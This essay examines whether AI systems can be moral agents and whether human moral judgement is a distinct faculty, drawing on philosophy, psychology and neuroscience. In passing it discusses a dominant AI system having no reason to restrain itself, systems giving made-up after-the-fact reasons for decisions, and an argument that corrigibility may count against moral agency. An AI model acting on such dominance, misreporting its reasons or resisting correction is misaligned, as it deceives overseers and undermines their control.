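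If language models can reason about relations, then an ability that Penn and colleagues thought only humans have came from larger networks and more text, since developers didn't build in a separate system for handling symbols. That would support Darwin's view that the underlying difference between human and animal minds is one of degree. The same ability in a baboon would be stronger evidence, because the models learned from text written by people who could already reason this way. And on Darwin's account, the ability would provide only the intellectual half of a conscience.

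### Agency as a profile

If the abilities behind moral agency vary separately, a single scale from "not an agent" to "agent" leaves out a lot. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes measuring agency along five dimensions instead.

| Dimension | What it measures | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | How consistently a system seeks certain states, and whether it weighs up outcomes | Make a reward worthless and see whether the system stops working for it |
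| Autonomy | Whether it starts acting unprompted and relies on what it has learned | See what it does when nobody gives it instructions |
| Efficacy | Whether it can change the world without a person in between | See how much human help it needs |
| Planning | How far ahead it can plan | See whether it gives up small gains now for larger ones later |
| Intentionality | Whether it acts for reasons that it can examine and reject | Test whether it revises its beliefs on new evidence and can assess its own reasons |

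The first test comes from experiments on animals. Researchers teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing because it wanted the food, but if it carries on, it was pressing out of habit.

Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often neither system meets that standard. The welfare system may plan months ahead, which a cat can't do, but the cat hunts without being prompted, while the welfare system starts only when someone opens a file. Neither is more of an agent overall, though they can be compared on each dimension.

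Dung wrote that language models without added tools lack autonomy and efficacy, because they wait for a prompt and produce only text. Developers have since connected many models to tools that let them run programs, browse websites and make purchases. Connecting the welfare system directly to the city's bank account would raise its efficacy without altering its mind. Some of what Dung measures therefore depends on a system's situation. For the same reason, the paralysed woman who can still betray a friend would score low on efficacy.

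Dung treats moral agency, which is acting on moral reasons, as a special form of agency and leaves it out of his five dimensions. Agency in general doesn't require acting on moral reasons, so a patient embezzler would score very high on all five. The dimension closest to morality is intentionality, where Dung borrows Korsgaard's idea that an agent treats its reasons as reasons and can approve or reject them. This turns much of what a Kantian requires into something that researchers could test for and that a system might have to some extent. Dung doesn't include consciousness in any of the dimensions, but he leaves open whether some forms of agency need it.

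The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton are more willing to connect agency with morality. Their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) lists seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all of this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and settles on the reef and a robot vacuum cleaner both have these capacities only to a low degree. More sophisticated agents also remember particular events, understand other minds and regulate themselves by norms. Chai and Railton want several measures instead of one score, including how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments and works with other agents.

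Chai and Railton suggest that human moral capacities are part of people's general problem-solving skills. A child who learns to see a quarrel from both sides, to predict who will get hurt and to explain herself is learning to solve problems and to be moral at the same time. This resembles Ayala's view, but Chai and Railton also bring back Darwin's condition. Natural selection gave people a tendency to care about one another, while AI systems, which developers train from scratch, have had no such history. They conclude that an AI system's "upbringing" needs as much attention as a child's, and that fixed rules won't be enough, because applying a rule well takes judgement that comes from practice.

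Chai and Railton also think that society could hold AI systems accountable without settling whether they have moral feelings. Courts already treat companies this way when they fine them, break them up or take away their licences. Suppose a driverless car that met every safety standard causes a crash, although its maker and its passenger both took proper care. A regulator could restrict what the system may do, and the system could learn from the penalty. It would be hard to know exactly what to penalise, since the program may run partly on distant computers and its developers may soon replace it.

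This kind of accountability covers only part of what people usually mean by moral agency. A company that stops selling a dangerous heater because of the fine has responded to an incentive, and its customers may still want to know whether anyone there was sorry. Chai and Railton argue that AI systems have a further reason to respect norms, because they too would benefit from a society that restrains bullies. A single dominant system would threaten other AI systems' plans as well as ours. But this gives a system that expects to be dominant no reason to restrain itself, and it gives a weaker system only a self-interested reason.

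Darwin's "essentially bad man" is restrained only by fear of penalties and a belief that cooperation serves his own interests. Children often start with similar motives, and share their toys because an adult is watching. Darwin thought that habit could lead people to obey even when no one is watching, but he was describing creatures that already had some sympathy, which habit could strengthen.

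## The view that only what a system can do matters

Some philosophers hold that anything that can do what moral agents do is a moral agent. The caseworker feels things and the welfare system may feel nothing, and these philosophers can accept that this is a real difference in kind. They deny that it has anything to do with moral agency. They disagree among themselves about how much a system must be able to do to qualify.

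Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend the least demanding version of this view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. Under what they call "mind-less morality", something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Animals, organisations and some computer programs would all qualify.

### Opening the matchboxes

Floridi and Sanders's argument depends on levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is the set of features that someone chooses to observe when describing a system. A buyer looks at a flat's price and number of bedrooms, while a fire inspector looks at its exits and wiring. They think that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing a level. At the chosen level, an agent must be interactive, meaning that it responds to its surroundings; autonomous, meaning that it can also change its state without being prompted; and adaptable,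 meaning that it can change the rules by which it does either.

*The Ethics of Information* (Floridi, 2013) illustrates this with Menace, a device for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and each box holds beads whose colours stand for the possible moves. An operator finds the right box, draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a loss, the operator throws away the beads that Menace played. After a draw, the operator puts each of those beads back with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

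Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads for each of the three opening moves, so that each move has a 33% chance. A single loss lowers the chance of repeating the same opening to 27%, a draw raises it to 38%, and a win raises it to 47%. After enough games, Menace stops losing. Whether it is an agent, according to Floridi, depends on what the observer can see:

| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
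|---|---|---|---|
| One game | Yes | Yes | No |
| A series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games, the beads and the operator's rules | Yes | Yes | No |

One game is too short to show any learning. Over a series of games, the results show that Menace's way of choosing moves changes. But someone who looks inside the boxes sees that the rules stay the same and only the number of beads changes, so at that level Menace isn't adaptable and isn't an agent.

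Floridi says the same of ordinary software, which can count as an agent for users who can't read its code but not for those who can. The welfare system might then be an agent while its code was hidden from the city that bought it, and stop being one once the city published the code. This is hard to believe, because the system would go on treating every family exactly as before.

Floridi's best defence is that people may be in the same position as Menace. If seeing how something works were enough to rule it out as a moral agent, neuroscience might one day show that there are no moral agents at all. This is a good reason not to disqualify a machine just because somebody can explain how it works. But it is equally a reason to say that Menace learns whether or not anyone has looked inside its boxes.

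Floridi also says that people choose a level for a purpose, and that the purpose is what needs defending. If the purpose is to decide whom to blame, the designer's level seems at least as relevant as the user's. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show how people and computers differ, and asks whether a program that rewrites itself could ever free its original designer from responsibility.

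### From agent to moral agent

Floridi holds that an agent is a moral agent if and only if it can cause moral good or evil. He imagines watching two agents, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both monitor a patient, make flexible decisions, and change their procedures based on earlier successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other a program, and Floridi thinks that if you can't tell which is which, you should agree that both are moral agents.

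But the camera does not show most of what we would want to know about H, such as whether H misread the chart or wanted the patient's money. Floridi would reply that we first have to identify H as the source of the harm, and that these questions come later, when we decide whether H is responsible.

On this account, people choose the features that matter, combine them into a number, and agree on how high the number may go. An agent is morally good if it stays within that limit and evil if it exceeds it. For example, an email filter is good if it misfiles no more than an agreed percentage of messages. Floridi says that even Menace could behave unethically. If a company sold it as the opponent in a computer game and it kept losing after its learning period, players would win too easily and get a false idea of their own skill.

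Suppose the city tolerates ten wrongful stoppages for every thousand honest families. Two caseworkers each handle a thousand such families and wrongly cut off nine. One misread nine confusing files, while the other picked out nine families she dislikes. Both are within the tolerance, so both count as morally good. The city could add a measure of bias to the formula, but a careful bully could choose her victims so that her bias didn't show up in any statistic. The threshold works for email filters because nobody suspects them of spite, but Floridi himself doubts that everything relevant about a human agent can be put into numbers.

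### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi admits that it would be ridiculous to blame a program. He separates accountability from responsibility. An agent that is the source of something morally good or bad is accountable for it, and is also responsible if it had the right intentions and knowledge. Oedipus, who killed his father without knowing the man was his father, is accountable for the killing but not responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog is accountable for saving a life, even though the rescue is only a game to the dog.

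Floridi requires little for moral agency. He calls the dog a moral agent without supposing that it has any moral motive, whereas Rowlands considers the gorilla only a moral subject, even though it may have acted out of concern.

He wants the wider category because it can be hard to find a person to blame for what software does. Teams write it, partly from components that others supplied, and it may learn after they have finished. He suggests dealing directly with the program, by modifying it, disconnecting it, or deleting it without a backup. These measures are sensible, but a manufacturer does much the same when it recalls a car with faulty brakes, and it doesn't need to consider the brakes a moral agent to do so.

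Floridi says that modifying a harmful program is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks to prevent a flood. The comparison is awkward for him because a river arguably meets his criteria for agency. It responds to rain, its bed keeps shifting between storms, and each flood changes the channel that the next one follows. He would do better to exclude rivers by requiring an agent to pursue goals. He grants that many programs would meet this requirement too, but leaves it out so that his account also covers groups and institutions.

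If a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be held responsible, then the programs Floridi calls moral agents don't qualify, and he wouldn't claim they do. To that extent, he is using the term differently. He disagrees in substance with other philosophers only in denying that a moral agent needs a mind.

### Consciousness and intention

Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, argues that agency requires a conscious mind. Himma thinks that only beings with intentional states, which are states about something, such as beliefs and desires, can act. A tree grows leaves, but growing leaves isn't an act. Dogs qualify as agents, but a moral agent must also grasp moral concepts and be able to deliberate about reasons, which only people can do. Himma thinks that deliberation and understanding both require consciousness, so a machine would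 have to be conscious to be a moral agent.

The usual reply is that we recognise moral agents without checking whether they are conscious. For example, we blame a colleague for lying without first examining his inner life. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, calls this the Epistemic Challenge and considers two answers. One is that we do know that other people are conscious. The other is that a concept can have a condition that is hard or impossible to check. People recognised gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers, but whether something is gold still depends on its atomic number.

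Gudmunsen tries to avoid both answers by limiting the challenge to nonhumans, whose consciousness we don't know about. But this weakens the challenge in another way, because it works for people only as a result of our being so good at telling which of them are moral agents, and we disagree about which animals and machines are. Himma's claim survives the challenge, but that doesn't show it is true, and he still has to explain what experience contributes to deliberation.

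The other main objection concerns intention. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, lists five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as action:

1. The agent has internal mental states, including an intention to act.
2. It does something outwardly.
3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

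Johnson accepts that computers meet the last four. The welfare system's internal states cause it to stop a payment, and a family suffers. But she holds that computers have no mental states. Even if we described some of their states as mental, she argues, these wouldn't include intentions, because intentions arise from an agent's freedom.

Gudmunsen replies by comparing machines with groups. A city council can intend to reduce fraud, even though that intention isn't located in any one councillor's brain. We say the council intends it because the aim guides what it votes for, funds and abandons. If guiding behavior in this way is enough to make something an intention, many machines already have intentions. Johnson could answer that a council's intentions are made out of people's intentions, whereas a machine's internal states aren't. But she would then need to show that intentions must be made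 out of something human, and it isn't enough to point out that all the familiar ones are.

Johnson also thinks Floridi and Sanders chose the wrong level of abstraction, because a level that separates a machine from the people who design and use it is irrelevant to whether the machine is a moral agent. Developers decided which patterns in a file look like fraud, the system applied them, and the office decided that nobody needed to call the family first. Johnson thinks we should evaluate all three. She calls computers "moral entities" because their behavior, unlike a falling rock's, reflects their designers' intentions.

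In the welfare office case, this is better guidance than Floridi's suggestion that we deal directly with the program. But it doesn't show that no machine could ever be a moral agent. Johnson says future computer systems will still be products of human decisions, however independently they behave. Many children are also products of human decisions, yet they grow up to be responsible for what they do.

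### Semler's more demanding version

Jen Semler agrees with Floridi and Sanders that a moral agent needn't be conscious, but she requires far more of moral agents than they do. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that a moral agent must be capable of intentional action, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. Véliz, one of her supervisors, thinks that a moral zombie couldn't be a moral agent.

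Semler imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who speaks English and gets on with people. Scientists can't work out what goes on inside TJ, whose brain might be made of gummy worms. Because intuition is unreliable in such a case, she proposes listing the capacities that moral agency requires and then checking whether TJ has them. Her approach is functionalist, meaning it identifies a capacity by what it does rather than what it is made of.

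This approach helps explain why consciousness might not be required for moral agency. A system has an intention if it settles on a course of action and guides its steps towards it. It responds to moral reasons if it notices that the family has a sick child, gives that fact suitable weight, and would have decided differently if the child had been well. Neither description mentions experience. Someone who thinks that consciousness is necessary must therefore identify a capacity that moral agency requires and that can't function without consciousness.

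Moral understanding is the most plausible candidate for an ability that requires experience. Semler's view requires that something that has never felt anything could understand why an eviction is bad. A man deaf from birth can understand that playing loud music at three in the morning wrongs his neighbours. Véliz would say that he can extrapolate from other things that have kept him awake, which an unconscious system can't do. A functionalist can then ask what mistakes the system would make as a result. If it would make some, someone could look for them and perhaps correct them. If it would make none in any possible case, the missing experience seems to make no difference to its decisions. Véliz can still insist that always deciding correctly isn't the same as understanding, and no further test of the decisions would refute her.

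Semler also distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can act wrongly, and a responsible moral agent can also be responsible for doing so. This looks like Floridi's separation of accountability from responsibility, but Semler requires more of the lesser kind of agent. She points out that if Tommy destroys a house, it matters whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Causing damage isn't enough for wrongdoing on her account, so Floridi's rescue dog wouldn't count as a deontic moral agent just by having an effect.

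She concludes that AI systems could be moral agents but that existing ones aren't. She argues that they lack mental states, whether having a belief depends on how others can best interpret one's behaviour or requires an internal state that represents something. She also finds that they have only a minimal level of the required moral competence. She submitted the thesis in January 2025, and newer models might do better on competence, which researchers can measure. New releases are less likely to change whether AI systems have mental states.

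Semler thinks it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to machines until they become moral agents, even if they decide accurately, because what ought to be a moral action becomes mere behaviour. This seems too strong. Suppose that caseworkers would wrongly cut off 200 of the city's 10,000 honest families and the system would cut off 10. The 190 families who would keep their homes could reasonably not mind whether their payments continue because of an action or a behaviour. Semler has identified something the office would lose by delegating, but the loss could be worth accepting.

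### When to prefer a conscious decision-maker

Suppose that engineers build a moral agent that isn't conscious. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler asks whether it should have the same roles as a human. One possible answer, which she calls "Indifference", is that there is no reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to an unconscious one for any moral decision. If two human doctors are equal in medical skill and both are competent moral agents, we have no reason to prefer either. Preferring a person to an equally competent machine might then seem to be prejudice in favour of our own species.

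Semler rejects Indifference, arguing that some decisions require more than moral agency. An unconscious agent isn't a moral patient and has no felt emotions, only states that function similarly. She thinks these differences matter when a decision involves a relationship or certain forms of responsibility. She doesn't claim that people make better decisions or have a greater right to make them.

When a woman with dementia may have to move into a care home, most people would want her daughter to decide, even if a machine knew the mother's wishes just as well. But they would also prefer the daughter to a kind and competent stranger, who is as conscious as she is, so it is the relationship they care about directly. Semler can reply that the machine, unlike the stranger, could never have become the mother's friend, because friendship requires affection that somebody feels. If so, consciousness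 matters indirectly, because certain relationships depend on it.

Responsibility gives her a more direct argument. If the welfare system wrongly leaves a family without heating, it could admit the mistake, explain it, repay the money and change its procedure, but it couldn't feel sorry. We can test whether that matters by itself by comparing two human caseworkers who are equally careful and make equally few mistakes. One would be miserable about leaving a child in the cold. The other has had a head injury, and would correct the mistake promptly but feel nothing. Many families would prefer the first, although they would be no safer, because they want the decision to be hard for the person who makes it.

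Both of these caseworkers are conscious, so the comparison supports Semler's point about emotion, not a general preference for conscious decision-makers. The preference can also be a bad guide, since someone who dreads guilt may avoid a risk she should take. But Indifference is the view that there is never any reason to prefer the conscious agent, so even a weak reason in a single case refutes it. When the office is only choosing which files to check first, the families have much less reason to care who chooses.

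A critic could draw a different conclusion from the same cases. If an unconscious agent can't take on every form of responsibility, perhaps it was never a full moral agent, and consciousness does matter to moral agency. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether being responsible includes being able to suffer for what one has done. An official who cuts a family off out of spite and dies in her sleep that night never feels remorse or faces a penalty, but she has still wronged them. The critic can reply that she could have felt remorse. But her act was wrong because of her spite and what the act did to the family, and any remorse would have come afterwards. Semler therefore seems right that feeling can affect who should decide without determining who can do wrong, provided that something without feelings could act for moral reasons.

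### Agency and good imitation

*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) proposes ten functional criteria for language models that make morally important decisions. Four are moral concordance (behaving consistently with widely accepted moral principles), context sensitivity, normative integrity (keeping to a set of values across cases) and corrigibility (accepting correction). The others are metaethical awareness, resilience, trustworthiness, partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination. Brophy applies the criteria to imaginary dilemmas for a self-driving bus, and reports that ChatGPT-4o simulated the bus's ethical reasoning effectively.

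These criteria can't distinguish a moral agent from a good imitation, and Brophy doesn't intend them to. He assumes that language models only simulate moral agency, and asks whether a model behaves enough like a moral agent for people to use it safely. A reliable imitation is sufficient for that purpose.

Some of the criteria would still expose a poor imitation. A model that gives different users opposite views about promises, which was Keshet's complaint, would do badly on normative integrity. But Brophy lets a model justify its decisions after the fact, as long as the reasons make sense to people and fit accepted norms. A system could therefore pass even if the reasons it gave were not the basis for its decisions.

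A stricter test would check whether the stated reasons affected the decision. Suppose the welfare system continues a family's payments and gives their sick child as the reason. The office can run the same file again without the child, and then with the illness described in unusual words. If the decision never changes without the child, and nothing else in the file would have justified it, the explanation was probably made up. This still tests what the system can do, but it looks for the responsiveness to reasons that Semler requires, not just for acceptable answers. For a functionalist, a system that passed every such test because it had the right internal organisation would no longer be imitating anything, but Himma would say that it might still lack what moral agency requires.

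Corrigibility may even count against moral agency. It makes a system safer, because people can change its behaviour when it goes wrong. A moral agent also listens to criticism, but she must be able to tell a good correction from a bad one. If an official adopted whatever moral view her supervisor gave her each morning, the families she wronged would hold the supervisor responsible.

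## Is human moral judgement a separate faculty?

Hutcheson thought people judge right and wrong with a sense that does nothing else. Darwin thought they use sympathy, memory and reasoning, which also serve other purposes. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested modern versions of both ideas, and their results can look contradictory, partly because "separate" can mean at least four things.

Reading has its own brain region, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words in people who can read. Chess has its own rules, but players apply them with ordinary memory and planning. Walking develops on its own schedule, and babies start at about the same age without lessons. Hunger motivates by itself, because a hungry person needs no other desire to make her look for food.

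Moral judgement could be separate in any of these ways without being separate in the others. Literate adults, for example, have a brain region specialised for recognising written words. That region can't have evolved for reading, because writing is only about five thousand years old, and children who get no lessons don't learn to read. A brain scan that found a "moral region" would therefore not show that people are born with one.

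### Rules that people can't state

The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser argue that people judge acts by rules they can't put into words, much as they speak grammatically without being able to explain the grammar. They took the idea from the linguist Noam Chomsky. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that the capacity for moral judgement and some basic limits on it are innate, and that each culture then settles on one of the moralities those limits allow.

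In 2007, Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues reported the answers of about 5,000 people to dilemmas on a website. In one, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and a passenger can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. About 85% said that she may. In another, a man on a footbridge can save the five only by pushing a heavy stranger in front of the train, and about 12% said that he may. Most people couldn't give a reason that explained the difference. Mikhail thinks they reach their verdicts in roughly these steps:

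1. They work out what causes what in the story.
2. They mark each effect as good or bad for somebody.
3. They assume that the person is aiming at the good effect. Whatever brings it about is a means, and anything else that happens is a side effect.
4. They apply rules. One forbids harming someone as a means, and another permits a harmful side effect if the good outweighs it and there is no better way to achieve it.

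In the footbridge case, the stranger's body is the means of stopping the train, whereas the death of the man on the side track is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well without him.

Pushing someone is also more violent than turning a train, so the researchers used a more similar pair of cases. In both, the side track loops back to the main line, and the five will die unless something on the loop stops the train. 56% said turning the train was permissible when a heavy man's body would stop it, and 72% said so when a heavy object would stop it and a man in front of the object would die.

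The difference suggests that people respond to whether a death is a means or a side effect, even when they can't state the distinction. But the difference is small if moral judgement is supposed to work like grammar. Nearly all English speakers reject "the cat mat the on sat", whereas more than half of these participants accepted using the man as a means. Also, only the rules in the last of Mikhail's steps are about right and wrong. Most of the steps work out things like causes and intentions, which a detective also has to do.

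### Learning more than anyone teaches

Chomsky argued that children couldn't work out the grammar of their language from what they hear unless they were born with some knowledge of what grammars are like. Mikhail makes a similar argument about morality, since children draw moral distinctions that few parents explain to them. By the age of three or four, they distinguish acts that have the same result but different intentions. A little later, they excuse someone who was wrong about the facts, such as a girl who took another child's coat thinking it was her own, but not someone who was wrong about whether stealing is allowed.

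The philosopher Shaun Nichols replies that children can learn a lot from which examples they hear. Suppose a boy hears adults tell off children for pushing others over, but never for failing to stop someone else from pushing. He might wonder whether the rule is "don't push people over" or the broader "don't let people get pushed over". Assume that the broader rule covers twice as many kinds of incident, and that he hears about a random selection of the incidents the true rule covers. The chance that ten examples in a row will all be about pushing is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, if the broader rule is true, and 100% if the narrower one is. A boy who began with no preference should now favour the narrower rule by about a thousand to one, although nobody has told him that doing and allowing are different.

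Children could learn what the word "dog" covers in the same way. If they only ever hear it used of dogs, they can infer that it probably doesn't mean "animal". So the same general method of learning could produce both vocabulary and moral rules. The learner must already be able to think of both rules, and Mikhail could say that this ability depends on innate knowledge. But a child needs the ideas of pushing, letting and intending to follow any story, so having them isn't the same as having a moral faculty.

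The philosopher Yuhan Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees with Nichols that people acquire moral rules through general learning, but doubts that the learning follows the laws of probability as closely as Nichols thinks. They disagree only about which general method children use, so neither view supports Mikhail's claim that moral judgement is a separate faculty.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, used a card puzzle to argue that some human reasoning is specialised. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. To test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", you have to turn over the A and the 7, but most people forget the 7. When the rule is that only adults may drink beer, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people correctly check the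 beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old.

According to the encyclopedia, Cosmides and Tooby concluded that moral judgement evolved as a specialised ability. But the puzzle doesn't really test moral judgement. A barman can spot an under-age drinker without thinking that under-age drinking is wrong. People also do well on the puzzle when it uses a safety rule, such as wearing a mask when handling a dangerous gas, and someone who breaks such a rule may be endangering only himself.

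### Hitting and wearing pyjamas

The psychologist Elliot Turiel looked for a separate path of development. He and his colleagues asked children how serious various acts were and whether they would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them. Some acts, such as hitting, hurt someone, while others, such as wearing pyjamas to school, only broke a custom. In 1981, Judith Smetana put similar questions to a few dozen preschool children, some of them under three. They tended to say that hitting would be wrong even without a rule against it, but their judgements about customs depended more on there being a rule.

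This is good evidence that children don't learn morality simply as a list of things adults forbid. Turiel thought that children work out the distinction, rather than being born with it, because the two kinds of act have different results. A child who gets hit cries whether or not the teacher allows hitting, whereas a boy who wears pyjamas only makes people stare.

Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues objected in 2007 that the researchers had used only harms that a child would meet in a playground. They asked more than 1,600 people online about other cases. In one, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor. About half of the participants accepted the whipping in a version set three hundred years ago, when it was legal and common, but hardly anyone accepted it in a version set on a modern ship. In another case, far more people accepted rough treatment of military trainees when the authorities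 permitted it than when they had banned it. If people judge harmful acts to be wrong regardless of the rules, a change in the rules shouldn't have had such an effect.

Turiel's defenders can reply that the two centuries differed in more than their rules. Participants may have assumed that sailors knew what they were signing up for, or that a captain without a radio had no gentler way to keep order. This reply is partly convincing, since people who think whipping was once necessary aren't treating it as a matter of custom. It works less well for the military case, where the training was the same and only the permission changed.

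In other experiments, people judged harmless acts the way they are thought to judge harmful ones. Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits into his water before drinking it, and many said this would be wrong even if the host didn't object. Disgust seems to be enough to make a rule feel independent of authority, so moral rules aren't the only ones that can feel that way.

Babies once seemed to provide the strongest evidence that moral judgement has an innate basis. In a 2007 experiment, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for one of the two, most chose the helper. In 2024, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published a replication by 37 laboratories that used video instead of live puppets. Of the 567 infants analysed, 49% chose the helper, about what chance would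 produce. The change to video may have affected the result, but the burden of proof is now on those who think infants prefer helpers.

### Dilemmas in the scanner

Brain research on morality began to grow quickly in 2001, when the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues tracked blood flow in the brains of nine people as they considered dilemmas like those about the train. Dilemmas that involved harming someone up close, such as the footbridge, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. In a 2004 study of 38 people, areas associated with deliberate control were more active when participants agreed to sacrifice one person in a difficult case.

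Greene concluded that an automatic emotional response usually makes us reject pushing the stranger, and that people who approve have used reasoning to override it. *Contextual and Perceptual Brain Processes Underlying Moral Cognition* reports the philosopher Guy Kahane's objection that sacrificing one person to save five is usually the counterintuitive answer in these dilemmas, so the extra brain activity may come from resisting an intuition of any kind rather than from adding up lives. A later reanalysis of the 2001 response times also found that a few unusual dilemmas had produced much of the effect.

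Even if Greene's theory is right, it doesn't require a separate moral faculty, because people also use reasoning to override an automatic response when they turn down cake on a diet.

### Damage to the brain

Scans show which brain areas are active during a task, but not whether the task requires them. Studying patients with brain injuries can help to show this. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of six people with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that people need for normal social emotions such as guilt and embarrassment. When a dilemma involved causing a personal and upsetting harm to save a larger number of lives, the patients were more willing than others to approve of the harm. They judged other kinds of dilemma normally.

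This fits the idea that emotion helps to produce some moral judgements, but fits less well with the idea that the patients simply feel less. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that such patients are unusually likely to reject a low offer in a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In that game they seem too angry rather than too calm. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, suggests that they have trouble considering anything beyond the situation in front of them, including the future and what other people intended. They judge a failed attempt to hurt someone mostly by the fact that nobody got hurt.

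McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory but also helps people imagine scenes in detail. These patients were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save others, and their skin showed stronger signs of emotional arousal. Perhaps someone who can't picture the five people on the track responds mainly to the horror of pushing one person to their death.

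Damage to the hippocampus changes moral verdicts, though the hippocampus isn't a moral organ. The ventromedial area may also affect moral judgement without being specific to it. Some patients can't recognise faces but can still recognise most other things, which is good evidence that face recognition is partly separate. A patient who had lost only moral judgement would be similar evidence for a moral faculty, but neurologists haven't described a clear case. The six patients, for example, could still judge most of the dilemmas.

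Researchers can also briefly disrupt a healthy brain. In a 2010 experiment that the encyclopedia describes, the psychologist Liane Young and colleagues used magnetic pulses to suppress the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear that people use to work out what others are thinking. Participants then gave less weight to whether someone had done harm on purpose. Their moral judgements changed because the pulses interfered with this ability, which people also use to play poker or plan a surprise party.

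### Everywhere and maybe nowhere

Young and Dungan (2011) reviewed this research in *Where in the brain is morality? Everywhere and maybe nowhere*. They concluded that moral judgement uses processes from all over the brain that also do other work, and that researchers hadn't found an area or system that deals only with morality.

Larger studies have mostly agreed. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people while they judged short descriptions of bad behaviour. Some acts were immoral, such as cheating in a test, and others were merely odd, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. The immoral acts produced more activity in brain areas that people use to think about other minds.

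The researchers then trained a program to tell from the fine pattern of a person's brain activity which kind of wrong they were judging, such as cruelty, unfairness or disloyalty. In UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, Hopp compares this to telling from activity in a visual area whether someone is looking at a house or a face. The program's success shows that the brain doesn't treat all wrongs alike, but not that each kind has its own system, because stories about cruelty and disloyalty also differ in what happens in them. The result is also consistent with a single system that receives information about many kinds of act and decides which are wrong. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* points out that people could use different mechanisms to understand theft and adultery but the same one to condemn both.

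*Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 50 articles, of which 22 used dilemmas (713 participants) and 28 used simpler moral tasks (755 participants). Both kinds of task activated a common set of areas, including the temporoparietal junction on both sides and the middle of the prefrontal cortex. The researchers then searched a large database of other studies to see what else activates this set. The best matches included "theory of mind", "mental states" and "mentalizing" as well as "moral".

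This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of articles suggests, because many of the studies compared moral judgement with tasks that hardly involve people, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Almost any social task would produce different brain activity from a grammar task. One of the 50 articles made the better comparison, between moral and other social problems, and reported six brain areas where moral conflicts produced more activity than social ones. That is some evidence for something specifically moral, but the study had only 16 participants, too few to rely on.

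### The same rules in different places

The best recent evidence for separate brain systems comes from *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026), which compared a moral task and a non-moral task designed to differ only in their subject. The 53 participants first rated 73 pictures of people, some of which showed violence or robbery, on how serious a wrong each picture showed and how much of a grey background it covered. Then, in the scanner, they saw the pictures in pairs. In some blocks they chose the picture that showed the worse wrong, and in others the one that covered more of the background. Both tasks used the same pictures and buttons.

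The same mathematical model fitted both kinds of choice. It assumes that a person collects noisy evidence for each option until the total reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up at a rate of *kE*, where *E* is the difference between the two pictures and *k* measures how efficiently the person uses it. Each equal increase in the difference multiplies the odds of a correct choice by the same amount. Someone who is right 60% of the time when two wrongs differ by 4 points on the scale should therefore be right about 77% of the time at 12 points and 94% at 28. People who were quick or cautious in one task also tended to be so in the other.

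As the moral choices became harder, brain activity rose at the back of the right temporoparietal junction and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Harder choices about size instead raised activity in visual areas and lowered it towards the front of the same junction. The researchers found no area that responded to difficulty in both kinds of choice.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that moral choices have their own neural basis, but they compared judging what people do to each other with judging the size of a rectangle. The areas that responded to moral difficulty might also have responded if participants had chosen which of two people looked more embarrassed. The researchers deliberately avoided social comparisons because judgements about people's race or gender, for example, can bring in moral ones. That precaution is sensible, but it means the experiment can't separate moral judgement from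 social judgement. The theory they take the experiment to support, that living in groups shaped the human brain, is also about social life in general.

The shared model doesn't show that moral judgement has no rules of its own, either. It describes only how a person compares two acts after she has rated how bad each one is. Mikhail's grammar is about how she arrives at those ratings.

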